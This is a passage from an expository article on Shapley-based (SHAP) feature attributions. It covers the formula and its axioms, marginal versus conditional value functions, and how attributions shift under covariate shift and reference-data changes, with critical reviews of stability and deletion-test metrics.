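# Stability of Shapley-based feature attributions when training and test distributions differ

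## What are Shapley attributions, and where does the data distribution enter?

Shapley-based feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. The model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ with $d$ features and returns a number, such as a credit score or a predicted blood pressure. An attribution assigns each feature a number $\phi_i$, which is positive if the feature raised this prediction and negative if it lowered it. The idea comes from game theory, and it spread through machine learning after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented it under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

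A feature attribution measures how much a feature raises or lowers a prediction relative to some baseline. For a linear model $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$ the obvious attribution is $\beta_ix_i$, but Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this choice compares every feature with zero, and what zero means depends on how the feature is coded. In one of their examples, which predicts an outcome from height, weight and gender, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. Shapley methods usually compare features with the values they take across some collection of cases instead. The explanation of a single prediction therefore depends on the distribution of those values and can change when the data do.

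### The formula and its weights

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). It divides the payoff of a whole group among its players, based on the payoff that each possible coalition of players would earn. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An employee's share is the extra profit they bring, averaged over the groups of colleagues who might already be there.

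For a model, the features take the place of the players. A coalition $S$ is a set of features treated as known, and $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The value function $v(S)$ is the rule that gives the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. With every feature known it returns the prediction, so $v(N)=f(x)$. With none known it returns the base value $v(\emptyset)$, the average output over some body of data. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

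$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of feature $i$, the change in expected output when $i$ becomes known in addition to the features in $S$. The fraction weights $S$ by the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when features are revealed one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely. Sarpong and Commey (2026) derive this weight in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* by counting orders. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$ and $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, out of $d!$ orders in all.

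With three features, for instance, four coalitions leave out feature 1. The empty coalition and the pair $\{2,3\}$ each have weight 1/3, and the single-feature coalitions $\{2\}$ and $\{3\}$ each have weight 1/6. With $d$ features, every coalition size gets the same total weight, $1/d$, split equally among the coalitions of that size. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition, and these weights make that description precise.

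### What the axioms settle

The usual argument for this formula is that it is the only one with four properties:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value, $\sum_i\phi_i=v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: if adding $i$ or adding $j$ has the same effect on every coalition that contains neither, then $\phi_i=\phi_j$.
- Null player: if adding $i$ never changes the value of any coalition, then $\phi_i=0$.
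- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

This sketch of the proof follows Sarpong and Commey. It begins with games in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains every member of some set $T$ and 0 otherwise. Features outside $T$ are null players and get nothing. Features inside $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them $1/|T|$. Once the constant $v(\emptyset)$ is subtracted, any value function is a weighted sum of such games in exactly one way. By linearity, each feature's attribution is then the same weighted sum of its shares in those games.

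Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from a different set of conditions. The main one was consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, its attribution must not fall. They claimed that symmetry followed from their other conditions. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample and restores symmetry as a separate condition, which corrects the theorem without changing the formula. For models with several outputs, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, prove that the four axioms force a separate calculation for each output, so it is enough to consider one output at a time in what follows.

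All of this takes $v$ as given, but a machine-learning model does not come with a value function, so someone has to construct one. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several constructions in use and find the results so different that they call the uniqueness theorem meaningless for this purpose. That is a little harsh, since the theorem does rule out other ways of sharing once people agree on $v$. But they are right that the corresponding statement about $f$ can fail even though the axioms hold for $v$.

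Two features with the same role in the model can get different credit purely because of the data. Take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2$, where each feature is independently 1 or 2, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the first and second features equal 2. For the input $(2,2)$, the attributions are $1-p$ and $1-q$, which differ whenever $p$ and $q$ do. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a violation of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, find it sensible, because the feature value further from its average contributes more to moving the prediction away from the average prediction.

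### Filling in the unknown features

Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the standard value function averages the model's output over many substitute values for the missing features. These substitutes come from the reference distribution $R$, also called background data. Below, $x_S$ denotes the known features and $X_{\bar S}$ denotes the rest.

The marginal value function draws the unknown features from $R$ without regard to the known ones:

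$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim R}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The conditional value function draws them from those cases in $R$ that agree with what is known:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim R}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

The marginal version is easy to compute. We take some rows of data, overwrite the columns in $S$ with the values from the explained input, run the model on each row and average the outputs. The conditional version is much harder because the data often has too few rows that match the input on $S$. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which perhaps nobody else in the data has. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in the explained input is unique, averaging over exact matches gives all features equal attributions, whatever the model. Practitioners therefore estimate the conditional expectation by assuming a Gaussian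 distribution, or by training a second model either to generate plausible values for the features outside $S$ or to predict $f$'s output from partial inputs. Each method introduces its own errors, and outside synthetic data nobody knows the true conditional expectation to check the estimates against.

The marginal and conditional value functions coincide when the features are independent, but can differ greatly when they are dependent. Janzing and colleagues give a minimal example with the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, which does not use the second feature. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data they always match. The prediction for $(1,1)$ is 1/2 above the average output. Marginal attributions give 1/2 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2. Conditional attributions give 1/4 to each, because $x_2=1$ implies $x_1=1$ in the data.

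Janzing and colleagues conclude that the conditional version is wrong in principle. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, however the real-world quantities behind those inputs are related, and that the effect of setting some inputs by hand is exactly the marginal expectation. On this argument, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP by the conditional expectation, and the marginal expectation they used as an approximation is the correct definition. Sundararajan and Najmi showed the effect of the conditional definition on real data. They predicted the progress of diabetes in 442 patients from ten features, using a Lasso regression, a linear model fitted so that weak coefficients drop to zero. Seven of the features dropped out of the model, but all seven still received credit under the conditional definition.

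Whether sharing credit this way is a fault depends on what the user wants to find out. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) treats scientific discovery as a case where it helps. In an experiment with RNA-sequencing data, conditional attributions of a sparse model recovered more of the relevant features than marginal ones did, though marginal attributions improved when the model spread its weight over correlated features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both versions. The conditional version requires a further model of how the features depend on one another, and the marginal version evaluates $f$ on combinations that the data may never contain, such as $(1,0)$ in the example above. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal attributions for studying how the model computes its output, and conditional ones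 for studying what information its predictions depend on. That division seems reasonable, but it means that a report of a feature's "SHAP value" is incomplete unless it specifies both the value function and the reference data.

### A worked example

Let $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$, with independent features that both have mean 0 in the reference distribution, and explain the prediction for $x=(1,1)$. Independence means that the marginal and conditional value functions are the same here. An unknown feature contributes its average, which is 0, so the four coalitions have the values

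$$v(\emptyset)=0,\qquad v(\{1\})=2,\qquad v(\{2\})=1,\qquad v(\{1,2\})=3.$$

If feature 1 becomes known first, the expected output rises from 0 to 2. If it becomes known second, the output rises from 1 to 3. The increase is 2 in both cases, so $\phi_1=2$. Feature 2 adds 1 in either order, so $\phi_2=1$. The base value of 0 plus the two attributions equals the prediction of 3.

For any linear model the marginal attributions have a closed form, which Chen and colleagues call LinearSHAP:

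$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean of feature $i$ in the reference data. The formula holds whether or not the features are correlated, while the conditional attributions generally depart from it once they are. The base value is $\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i\mu_i$. (Lundberg and Lee's original statement gives just the intercept $\beta_0$, which is correct only if the terms $\beta_i\mu_i$ cancel out, as they do here.)

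### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

With $d$ features there are $2^d$ coalitions, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. With more features than that, software needs a faster method.

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's paper, turns the problem into a regression. It represents each coalition as a row of ones and zeros, one for each known feature, and fits a linear function to the values $v(S)$ by weighted least squares. A coalition that is neither empty nor full gets the weight

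$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

which is largest for very small and very large coalitions. For the empty and the full coalition the weight is infinite, and the algorithm instead requires the fit to match the base value and the prediction exactly. With every coalition included, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. In practice the algorithm samples coalitions, so its answers carry some random error. It works for any model, because it needs only the outputs, and by default it uses the marginal value function.

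TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute attributions faster. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) reduced the running time for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$ from order $TL2^d$ to order $TLD^2$. They report explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. Their algorithm starts at the root of each tree and, at a split on a known feature, follows the branch that matches the input's value. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went that way. The tree stores those counts, so the user supplies no reference data. This path-dependent TreeSHAP approximates conditional attributions, but so loosely that Sundararajan and Najmi wrote to Lundberg to ask which feature distribution it assumed.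 He replied that it was the one generated by the tree. A later variant, interventional TreeSHAP, takes an explicit set of reference rows and computes marginal attributions exactly.

### Covariate shift and active learning

A model learns from examples that pair an input $x$ with an outcome $y$. Between training and use, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ can change, and so can $p(y\mid x)$, the distribution of outcomes for a given input. In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a hospital might train a risk model mostly on young patients, and a second hospital might use it mostly on old ones. This is covariate shift if patients with the same measurements have the same risk at both hospitals. If a new drug has lowered the risk for patients with the same measurements, then $p(y\mid x)$ has changed, which is often called concept shift or concept drift.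 In practice, both distributions often change.

The Shapley formula for a prediction does not include the outcome $y$, although variants that explain the model's error do. If the model, the input and the reference data stay fixed, a change in $p(y\mid x)$ therefore leaves every attribution unchanged, even when it makes the predictions wrong. It can affect the attributions only after someone retrains the model. A change in $p(x)$ can affect them more directly, because the calculation uses inputs both as the points to be explained and as the reference data. It can also shift inputs into regions where the model had few training examples, and its outputs there may depend more on the fitting method than on evidence.

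Active learning deliberately skews the training distribution. Labels are often expensive, since a radiologist may have to read every scan, so an algorithm chooses which examples to label rather than sampling them at random. It trains a model on a few labelled examples, ranks the unlabelled ones by a score called an acquisition function, sends the highest-ranked to a person for labelling, and trains again. One common score favours the examples on which the current model is least certain. After some rounds, the labelled set is full of borderline cases and no longer resembles the pool it came from. The relation between inputs and labels is unchanged, so the difference between the labelled set and the pool is a covariate shift created by the selection procedure.

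### Three distributions behind one number

Data enter the linear formula $\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ in three places. The coefficient $\beta_i$ comes from the training data, the mean $\mu_i$ from the reference data, and the value $x_i$ from the input being explained. Over many explanations, these inputs have a distribution too. More complicated models lack such a simple formula, but their attributions depend on the same three sources.

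The model, the reference data and the explained inputs can each change alone. If a bank keeps last year's model and reference file while a different kind of applicant starts to apply, only the explained inputs change. In the worked example, going from $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$ changes the attributions from 2 and 1 to 6 and 1, with the same model and reference data. If an analyst instead replaces the reference file with this year's applicants, an old application can get new attributions from the same model because it is now compared with different applicants. If the bank retrains on newer records and explains the same old application against the same old reference file, any difference in the attributions comes from the model.

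Common practice makes these cases hard to tell apart. People often draw the reference rows from the training set, so retraining changes the reference distribution along with the model. Path-dependent TreeSHAP links the two even more closely, because in place of reference data it uses branch counts that come from the training examples and are stored in the trees. If the attributions for an old application change after such a model is retrained, one cannot tell from the attributions alone whether the cause was new splits and leaf values or only new counts.

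## What makes attributions coherent, and how is that tested?

An attribution can change because the model, the reference data or the explained input has changed, and a user may well want the attribution to reflect some of those changes. To call a change in an attribution a fault, one must first specify which attributions should agree. "Coherence" here means that those attributions do agree. The literature has no single criterion for coherence, and researchers use "consistency", "stability" and "robustness" so differently that two papers with the same word in their titles may test different things.

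For example, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, use "consistency" both for how a method treats duplicated features and for how its output changes as a model trains. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, use "consistency" and "stability" interchangeably for the resemblance between explanations of different inputs. At least five separate requirements go by these names:

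- Rerun agreement: repeating the calculation with the same model, input and settings gives nearly the same attributions.
- Robustness to the input: similar inputs to one model get similar attributions.
- Retraining stability: models trained on similar data give similar attributions for the same input.
- Stable averages: the average attributions over a population move little when the population shifts a little.
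- Consistency over time: explanations given on different dates contradict each other only if the provider states a reason.

A method can meet some of these criteria and fail others. An exact calculation on a decision tree gives the same numbers on every run, but if the tree splits at an income of 30,000, applicants who earn 29,999 and 30,001 can get very different attributions. The model's predictions also jump at that point, so attributions that changed smoothly would misdescribe it. Stability under retraining depends as much on the training procedure as on the explanation method, since *EvoXplain* (2025) documents models with indistinguishable predictions and substantially different attributions. Consistency over time concerns what people are told, so a bank can consistently tell an applicant in March that her savings counted against her and in June that they counted in her favour, if it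 also says that it replaced the model in May.

Lundberg and Lee's consistency axiom, under which a feature's attribution cannot fall if none of its contributions has fallen, is different from all five. Suppose retraining changes the model in the earlier worked example from $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$ to $f(x)=x_1+2x_2$. Feature 2 now adds more to every coalition, so its attribution rises from 1 to 2, as the axiom requires. Feature 1 adds less, and its attribution drops from 2 to 1. The axiom holds even though the order of the features has reversed. Because it restricts the direction in which an attribution may move but not how far, a proof that SHAP is "consistent" in this sense provides no information about its stability under retraining.

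### Comparing two explanations

Most tests reduce to a comparison of two lists of attributions, $\phi$ and $\phi'$, for the same $d$ features. Four measures are common. L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the lists:

$$\|\phi-\phi'\|=\sqrt{\sum_i(\phi_i-\phi'_i)^2}.$$

Cosine similarity compares their directions and ignores their overall size. It runs from −1 to 1:

$$\cos(\phi,\phi')=\frac{\sum_i\phi_i\phi'_i}{\|\phi\|\,\|\phi'\|}.$$

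Top-$k$ overlap compares the sets $T_k$ and $T'_k$ of the $k$ features with the largest absolute attributions. The usual version, the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set:

$$J_k=\frac{|T_k\cap T'_k|}{|T_k\cup T'_k|}.$$

Rank correlation compares the whole ordering. If $r_i$ and $r'_i$ are the ranks of feature $i$ in the two lists and there are no ties, Spearman's version is

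$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i(r_i-r'_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

Suppose a lender's model puts an applicant's probability of repayment 0.42 above the base value, and the features are income, savings, years in the current job and existing debt, in that order. Here are three possible explanations:

- A: 0.30, 0.11, 0.10, −0.09
- B: 0.34, 0.09, 0.10, −0.11
- C: 0.20, 0.09, 0.07, 0.06

All three add up to 0.42, as efficiency requires. With features ranked by absolute attribution, the measures come out as follows.

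| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 0.049 | 0.184 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.996 | 0.867 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.33 | 1 |
| Rank correlation | 0.2 | 1 |

No attribution changes by more than 0.04 between A and B, and the cosine similarity is almost perfect. But three of the features were nearly tied, so these small changes are enough for debt to replace savings as the second most important feature, and the rank correlation drops sharply. The rank correlation between A and C is perfect, even though debt lowers the prediction in A and raises it in C. Ranking by signed values would not reveal this change, because debt ranks last in both A and C.

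The right measure depends on how people use the explanation. A lender that must give a rejected applicant the main reasons needs the top features and their signs to stay the same, while someone who uses the attributions as quantities cares more about L2 distance. L2 distance depends on the scale of the output, so values computed on probabilities and log-odds are not comparable. None of the four measures counts sign changes, but they are easy to count separately and seem well worth counting.

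### Noise between runs

Common SHAP settings often fail the requirement of rerun agreement, even though it looks like the easiest to meet. KernelSHAP samples coalitions, and it usually also uses a small random sample of reference rows, often 100, because it has to run the model on every row for every coalition.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the effect. They use "explanation multiplicity" for the case in which one procedure, applied repeatedly to one prediction, yields substantively different explanations. Formally, for two independent runs and a measure of disagreement $\delta$, multiplicity is present at level $(\tau,\alpha)$ if

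$$\Pr\bigl[\delta(\phi,\phi')>\tau\bigr]\ge\alpha.$$

They used four datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants), Diabetes (392 patients), ACS Income (45,960 people) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers). They trained five kinds of model on each, from decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. In one part of the study, they isolated the explainer by holding the model and input fixed and running the explainer five times, each time with a new draw of 100 reference rows. For each input, they counted how many of the ten pairs of runs disagreed by more than a threshold $\tau$.

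Hwang and colleagues set the thresholds using simulated explanations. For rankings, they drew random orderings from a statistical model in which an ordering becomes less likely with every pair of features ordered differently from a common ranking. They then used the smallest average distance over a range of settings as the threshold. For the top three features, replacing a single feature is enough to exceed it.

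With KernelSHAP and the FT-Transformer, the top three features differed by that standard in 28% of pairs on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes, 24% on ACS Income and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. On Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs. The top feature was much more stable on German Credit and Diabetes, where the feature that ranked first on average also ranked first in 96–97% of individual runs. KernelSHAP had a budget of 1,024 coalitions, which covers every coalition for the three datasets with ten features or fewer, so the disagreement on those datasets should come from the reference rows. German Credit has 16 features and therefore 65,536 coalitions, so coalition sampling adds noise that the experiment did not control.

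The share of pairs whose L2 distance exceeded the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. Hwang and colleagues call this an illusion of stability, but the contrast comes partly from the thresholds. Their L2 threshold assumes explanations with a total size of 0.4, and their formula sets it at about 0.125 for Give Me Some Credit. Explanations based on 100 random rows differed from those based on the full training data by only 0.006 to 0.010 on average, so an explanation could change by ten times that much and still fall below the threshold. The changes in the leading feature are more convincing because they don't depend on a threshold.

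Anyone who blames a change in attributions on distribution shift has to measure this noise first. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs a minute apart would change the leading reason for about 40% of applicants. If the lender explained the same applicants in January and June and found that the leading reason had changed for 40% of them, the difference could therefore be noise rather than population drift.

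In the linear formula $\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, estimating $\mu_i$ from $K$ random rows gives the attribution a standard error of $|\beta_i|\sigma_i/\sqrt K$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$. With 100 rows, that is $0.1|\beta_i|\sigma_i$, and the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about $0.14|\beta_i|\sigma_i$. A real shift of $0.1\sigma_i$ in the reference mean would change the attribution by less than that. Averaging over thousands of applicants doesn't reduce this error if one run explains them all, because every explanation uses the same rows and so contains the same error.

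An analyst studying the inputs or the model can most simply use the same reference rows and random seeds on both dates. An analyst studying the reference data can instead run the explainer several times on each date and check whether explanations differ more between dates than within each date.

Less random reference data can also reduce the noise. Hwang and colleagues found that summarising the training set by k-means cluster centres greatly reduced the variation between runs. However, the centres follow a different distribution from the data, so the explanations converge to different values. With k-means, the top three features for the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit differed from those obtained with the full training set in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random rows.

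Attributions generally varied more for predictions near 50%, but feature rankings also changed for confident predictions, those above 90% or below 10%. On Give Me Some Credit, several models showed more disagreement for confident predictions than for those near 50%. According to the researchers, this happens because several features with small, nearly equal attributions can easily swap places.

### Similar inputs

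Testing robustness to the input requires deciding which inputs count as similar. Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, use counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an input that would receive a different decision. For each input, they generate plausible counterfactuals with the program DiCE, pool results from several random seeds, remove duplicates and keep the $K$ nearest. They then measure how much each feature's attribution changes between the input and these neighbours. They test logistic regression, a neural network and several tree-based models on four datasets common in fairness research, and compare stability between groups of people.

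The design removes one source of noise, since every explanation uses the same reference data. Changing to plausible neighbours is also closer to real variation than adding random noise to a table, which can produce an applicant with 2.3 children. But a counterfactual crosses the decision boundary, so the model's output has to change, and by efficiency the attributions have to change with it. With a fixed base value, the changes in the attributions must add up to the change in output, which implies

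$$\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|\ge\frac{|f(x')-f(x)|}{\sqrt d}.$$

Käsbohrer and colleagues attribute the model's log-odds to its features. If the log-odds change by 2 and there are 16 features, the attributions must move by at least 0.5 in L2 distance, however good the explanation. People far from the decision boundary need larger changes to cross it, so a group with more such people can look less stable for that reason alone. The study reports distance to the boundary alongside its results, and readers need that figure to interpret any difference between groups.

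The Explanation Stability Score of Sakib and colleagues takes a much looser view of similarity. It is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP attributions of inputs with the same label:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac1M\sum_{(x,x')}\cos\bigl(\phi(x),\phi(x')\bigr),$$

where the sum runs over $M$ same-label pairs. The researchers explained three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, which classified film reviews as positive or negative. They then replaced about 20% of the words with synonyms and computed the score again. On the test set of SST-2, a collection of short review sentences, BERT's score fell from 0.110 to 0.095, a difference that they report as statistically significant ($p=0.021$). RoBERTa scored 0.200 and fell to 0.179, while DistilBERT scored only 0.006 before the change and 0.005 after it.

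A low score does not establish that a model reasons inconsistently, although the researchers interpret it that way. Two negative reviews may share almost no words, with one complaining about the plot and the other about the acting, and a model that reads both correctly should give them different explanations. The synonym test has a related problem. The researchers compute the score separately for the original and altered sentences, so the drop shows that altered sentences with the same label resemble each other slightly less than the originals do. A direct test of robustness would compare each sentence with its own altered version. SHAP also had only 100 model evaluations per sentence, so an unknown part of the disagreement is sampling noise, and the researchers acknowledge that their score includes it.

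### Average drift and the reliability index

Sengupta and colleagues try to put several requirements on one scale. Their Explanation Reliability Index converts a drift $\Delta$, the distance between explanations before and after some change, into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{ERI}=\frac1{1+\Delta}.$$

Different changes give different components. ERI-S adds small random noise to the input, ERI-R introduces a redundant feature, ERI-M compares successive versions of a model, and ERI-T averages the distance between explanations at neighbouring points in a time series. The component for distribution shift, ERI-D, compares average attributions under two input distributions $P$ and $P'$:

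$$\Delta_D=\operatorname{dist}\bigl(\mathbb E_{x\sim P}[\phi(x)],\,\mathbb E_{x\sim P'}[\phi(x)]\bigr),\qquad \text{ERI-D}=\frac1{1+\Delta_D}.$$

Sengupta and colleagues also prove an upper bound on $\Delta_D$ for methods whose attributions vary smoothly with the input. A later section covers bounds of this kind.

A low ERI-D score can reflect a real difference between the two populations, even when the explanations are correct. In the worked example, $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$ and the reference distribution has mean 0. If the mean of $x_1$ among the explained inputs rises from 0 to 0.5, the average attribution of feature 1 rises from 0 to 1, so ERI-D with L2 distance is 0.5. This change in attribution is correct because feature 1 now raises the typical prediction.

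A high score can be just as misleading, because changes in opposite directions cancel in an average. Suppose $x_1$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability before the shift, and −3 or 3 with equal probability after it. Its attribution triples in size for every case, from ±2 to ±6, but both averages are 0, so ERI-D is a perfect 1. The choice of reference data can also hide a shift. If the analyst always uses the population being explained as the reference distribution, the average attribution of every feature in a linear model is 0 before and after the shift, so ERI-D equals 1 however far the population has moved. A useful report of average drift would at least include the spread of the attributions and state whether the reference data changed.

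The main experiments test the other components but not ERI-D. Sengupta and colleagues used DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, with 100 reference samples to explain networks for brain recordings, human activity recognition and Norwegian electricity demand. Under input noise, DeepSHAP's drift was 0.95, 0.76 and 0.98 on the three datasets, which corresponds to ERI-S scores of 0.51, 0.57 and 0.51.

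It would be unwise to rank explanation methods by this table. One of the reported drifts for SHAP is −0.29, but a distance cannot be negative. A method that assigned random numbers also had a lower temporal drift than SHAP on all three datasets (0.006 against 0.88 for electricity demand), although the accompanying text describes random explanations as extremely unstable.

ERI-T comes closest to a test of consistency over time, but it doesn't account for why an explanation changed. If a cold spell makes temperature the main driver of electricity demand, the explanation should change, yet the score still falls. Sengupta and colleagues expect abrupt changes when the underlying conditions change. We can't tell from the score whether a change was justified without a record of what else changed.

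Stability scores also don't transfer from one explanation method to another. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared three neural networks for chest X-rays, each with near-perfect accuracy, using methods that highlight the image regions behind a prediction. InceptionV3 was the most stable network under LayerCAM, but under Grad-CAM++ its score was 17.3% lower and DenseNet201 ranked first. These methods are not Shapley-based, but the same caution applies to calling a model's explanations stable based on SHAP alone.

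### Perfectly stable and useless

A method that returns the same attributions for every input and every model passes nearly every test so far. Sengupta and colleagues tested such a method, the constant explainer, on their own index. Its attributions did not drift under noise, redundancy or the passage of time, so it scored a perfect 1. They also measured how much of the variance in the outcome each method's top-ranked features explained. This share was about 0 for the constant explainer and 0.87 for a method based on the model's gradients, even though the gradient method's ERI-T was only 0.21.

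Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Their own comparison casts doubt on whether it is necessary, since the most useful method was also the least stable over time. MCIR, the dependence-based measure they favour in the main experiments, has a drift of exactly 0 on every dataset. According to a note in the paper, the drift is 0 by construction, so these results are not evidence that MCIR performed well.

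A stability test therefore needs to be paired with a test of whether the attributions describe the model at all. The usual test deletes the features with the highest attributions and measures how much the prediction changes. Sakib and colleagues masked the five most important words in each review. On the SST-2 test set, BERT's confidence in its original answer fell by only 0.02 on average.

### Deletion tests create their own shift

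Deleting a feature means replacing it with something else, such as a grey patch in an image or a mask symbol in a sentence. The altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, so a test meant to check an explanation under familiar conditions introduces a distribution shift. If the model's confidence falls, it may have lost important evidence or may just handle altered inputs badly, and the change in prediction doesn't show which. The marginal value function has the same problem because it also runs the model on artificial inputs.

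ROAR ("remove and retrain") addresses this by training a new model. The tester computes attributions for every example in the training and test sets, removes a fixed share of the highest-ranked features from each example, retrains the model from scratch on the altered data and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on altered inputs, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. The better the explanation, the more accuracy should fall compared with removing features at random. Hooker and colleagues introduced the test in 2019 and found that many popular explanation methods did no better than random.

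*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., AAAI 2026) argues that ROAR tests the wrong property. An attribution describes which features this model uses, whereas ROAR tests whether the explanation has found all the features that any model could use. In the earlier example of two identical columns, marginal attributions correctly credit only the column that the model uses. If that column is removed, a retrained model can get the same information from the other with no loss of accuracy, so ROAR would mark a correct explanation as a failure.

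Their main complaint is what they call the Sign issue. ROAR removes the features with the highest attributions first, so features with large negative attributions remain, and these often carry a lot of information. In image classification, a region may contain evidence for the correct class but stronger evidence for another one. If it adds 1 to the score of the correct class and 2 to the score of the only other class, the probability of the correct class falls and the region's attribution is negative. After ROAR removes the better evidence, the retrained model can use this region to recognise the correct class.

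Cai and colleagues propose reversing the test with "keep and retrain", which keeps the features with the highest attributions, deletes the rest and counts high accuracy after retraining as a success. A variant that needs less computation adjusts only the final layer of the original network. They estimate that using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time reduces computation by a factor of 100.

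The researchers compared three gradient-based methods on three image datasets, with 90% of each image removed. Under ROAR, all three looked worse than random. Under the new tests, Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, came first every time. They also measured the gap in accuracy between keeping the highest-ranked features and removing them, averaged over different amounts of deletion. For Integrated Gradients, the gap was 72 percentage points on MNIST's handwritten digits and about 20 on the other two datasets. For plain gradients, it was 26 points on MNIST and slightly below zero on the others.

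The example with identical columns is enough to establish the objection to ROAR. The case for the replacement test is weaker. Cai and colleagues, who did not test SHAP, expected on theoretical grounds that Integrated Gradients would win, and they count its win as evidence for their test, which is somewhat circular. The expectation also failed on one of their larger models, an image transformer called SwinT, where Integrated Gradients did little better than random deletion. They explain this by flaws in Integrated Gradients, though a fault in the test could produce the same result.

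Retraining also creates problems that neither version fully removes. The explanation determines which pixels stay, so their positions alone may reveal the class to a model trained on the altured images. The final accuracy also measures a new model, while the attributions describe the original. Retraining only the final layer reduces this mismatch, but the more the model adapts to the deletions, the less the result reflects the original model.

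## How do attributions change when the model stays fixed but the data change?

The prediction for an input depends only on the model, but its attributions also depend on the reference data. In the earlier example, $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, the attributions are 2 and 1 when both reference means are 0. If new reference data raise only the mean of $x_1$, from 0 to 1, its attribution, $\phi_1=2(1-\mu_1)$, falls from 2 to 0. The base value, $2\mu_1+\mu_2$, rises from 0 to 2, and the prediction is still 3.

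| Reference mean of $x_1$ | Base value | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

In the last row, $x_1=1$ is below average, so it now lowers the prediction. For any linear model, raising the reference mean of feature $i$ by $\delta$ lowers its marginal attribution by $\beta_i\delta$ for every input and raises the base value by the same amount. Differences between people's attributions for a feature therefore stay the same. If one applicant's income contributes 0.3 more than another's, it does so whatever the reference data.

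Attributions can change even when the base value doesn't, because shifts in different features can cancel out in the base value. If the reference means move from $(0,0)$ to $(1,-2)$, the base value is still 0, but the attributions change from 2 and 1 to 0 and 3.

In a linear model only a feature's own mean matters. Other models are less tidy. For $f(x)=x_1x_2$ with independent features, the attribution of feature 1 at $(1,1)$ is

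$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-\mu_1)(1+\mu_2).$$

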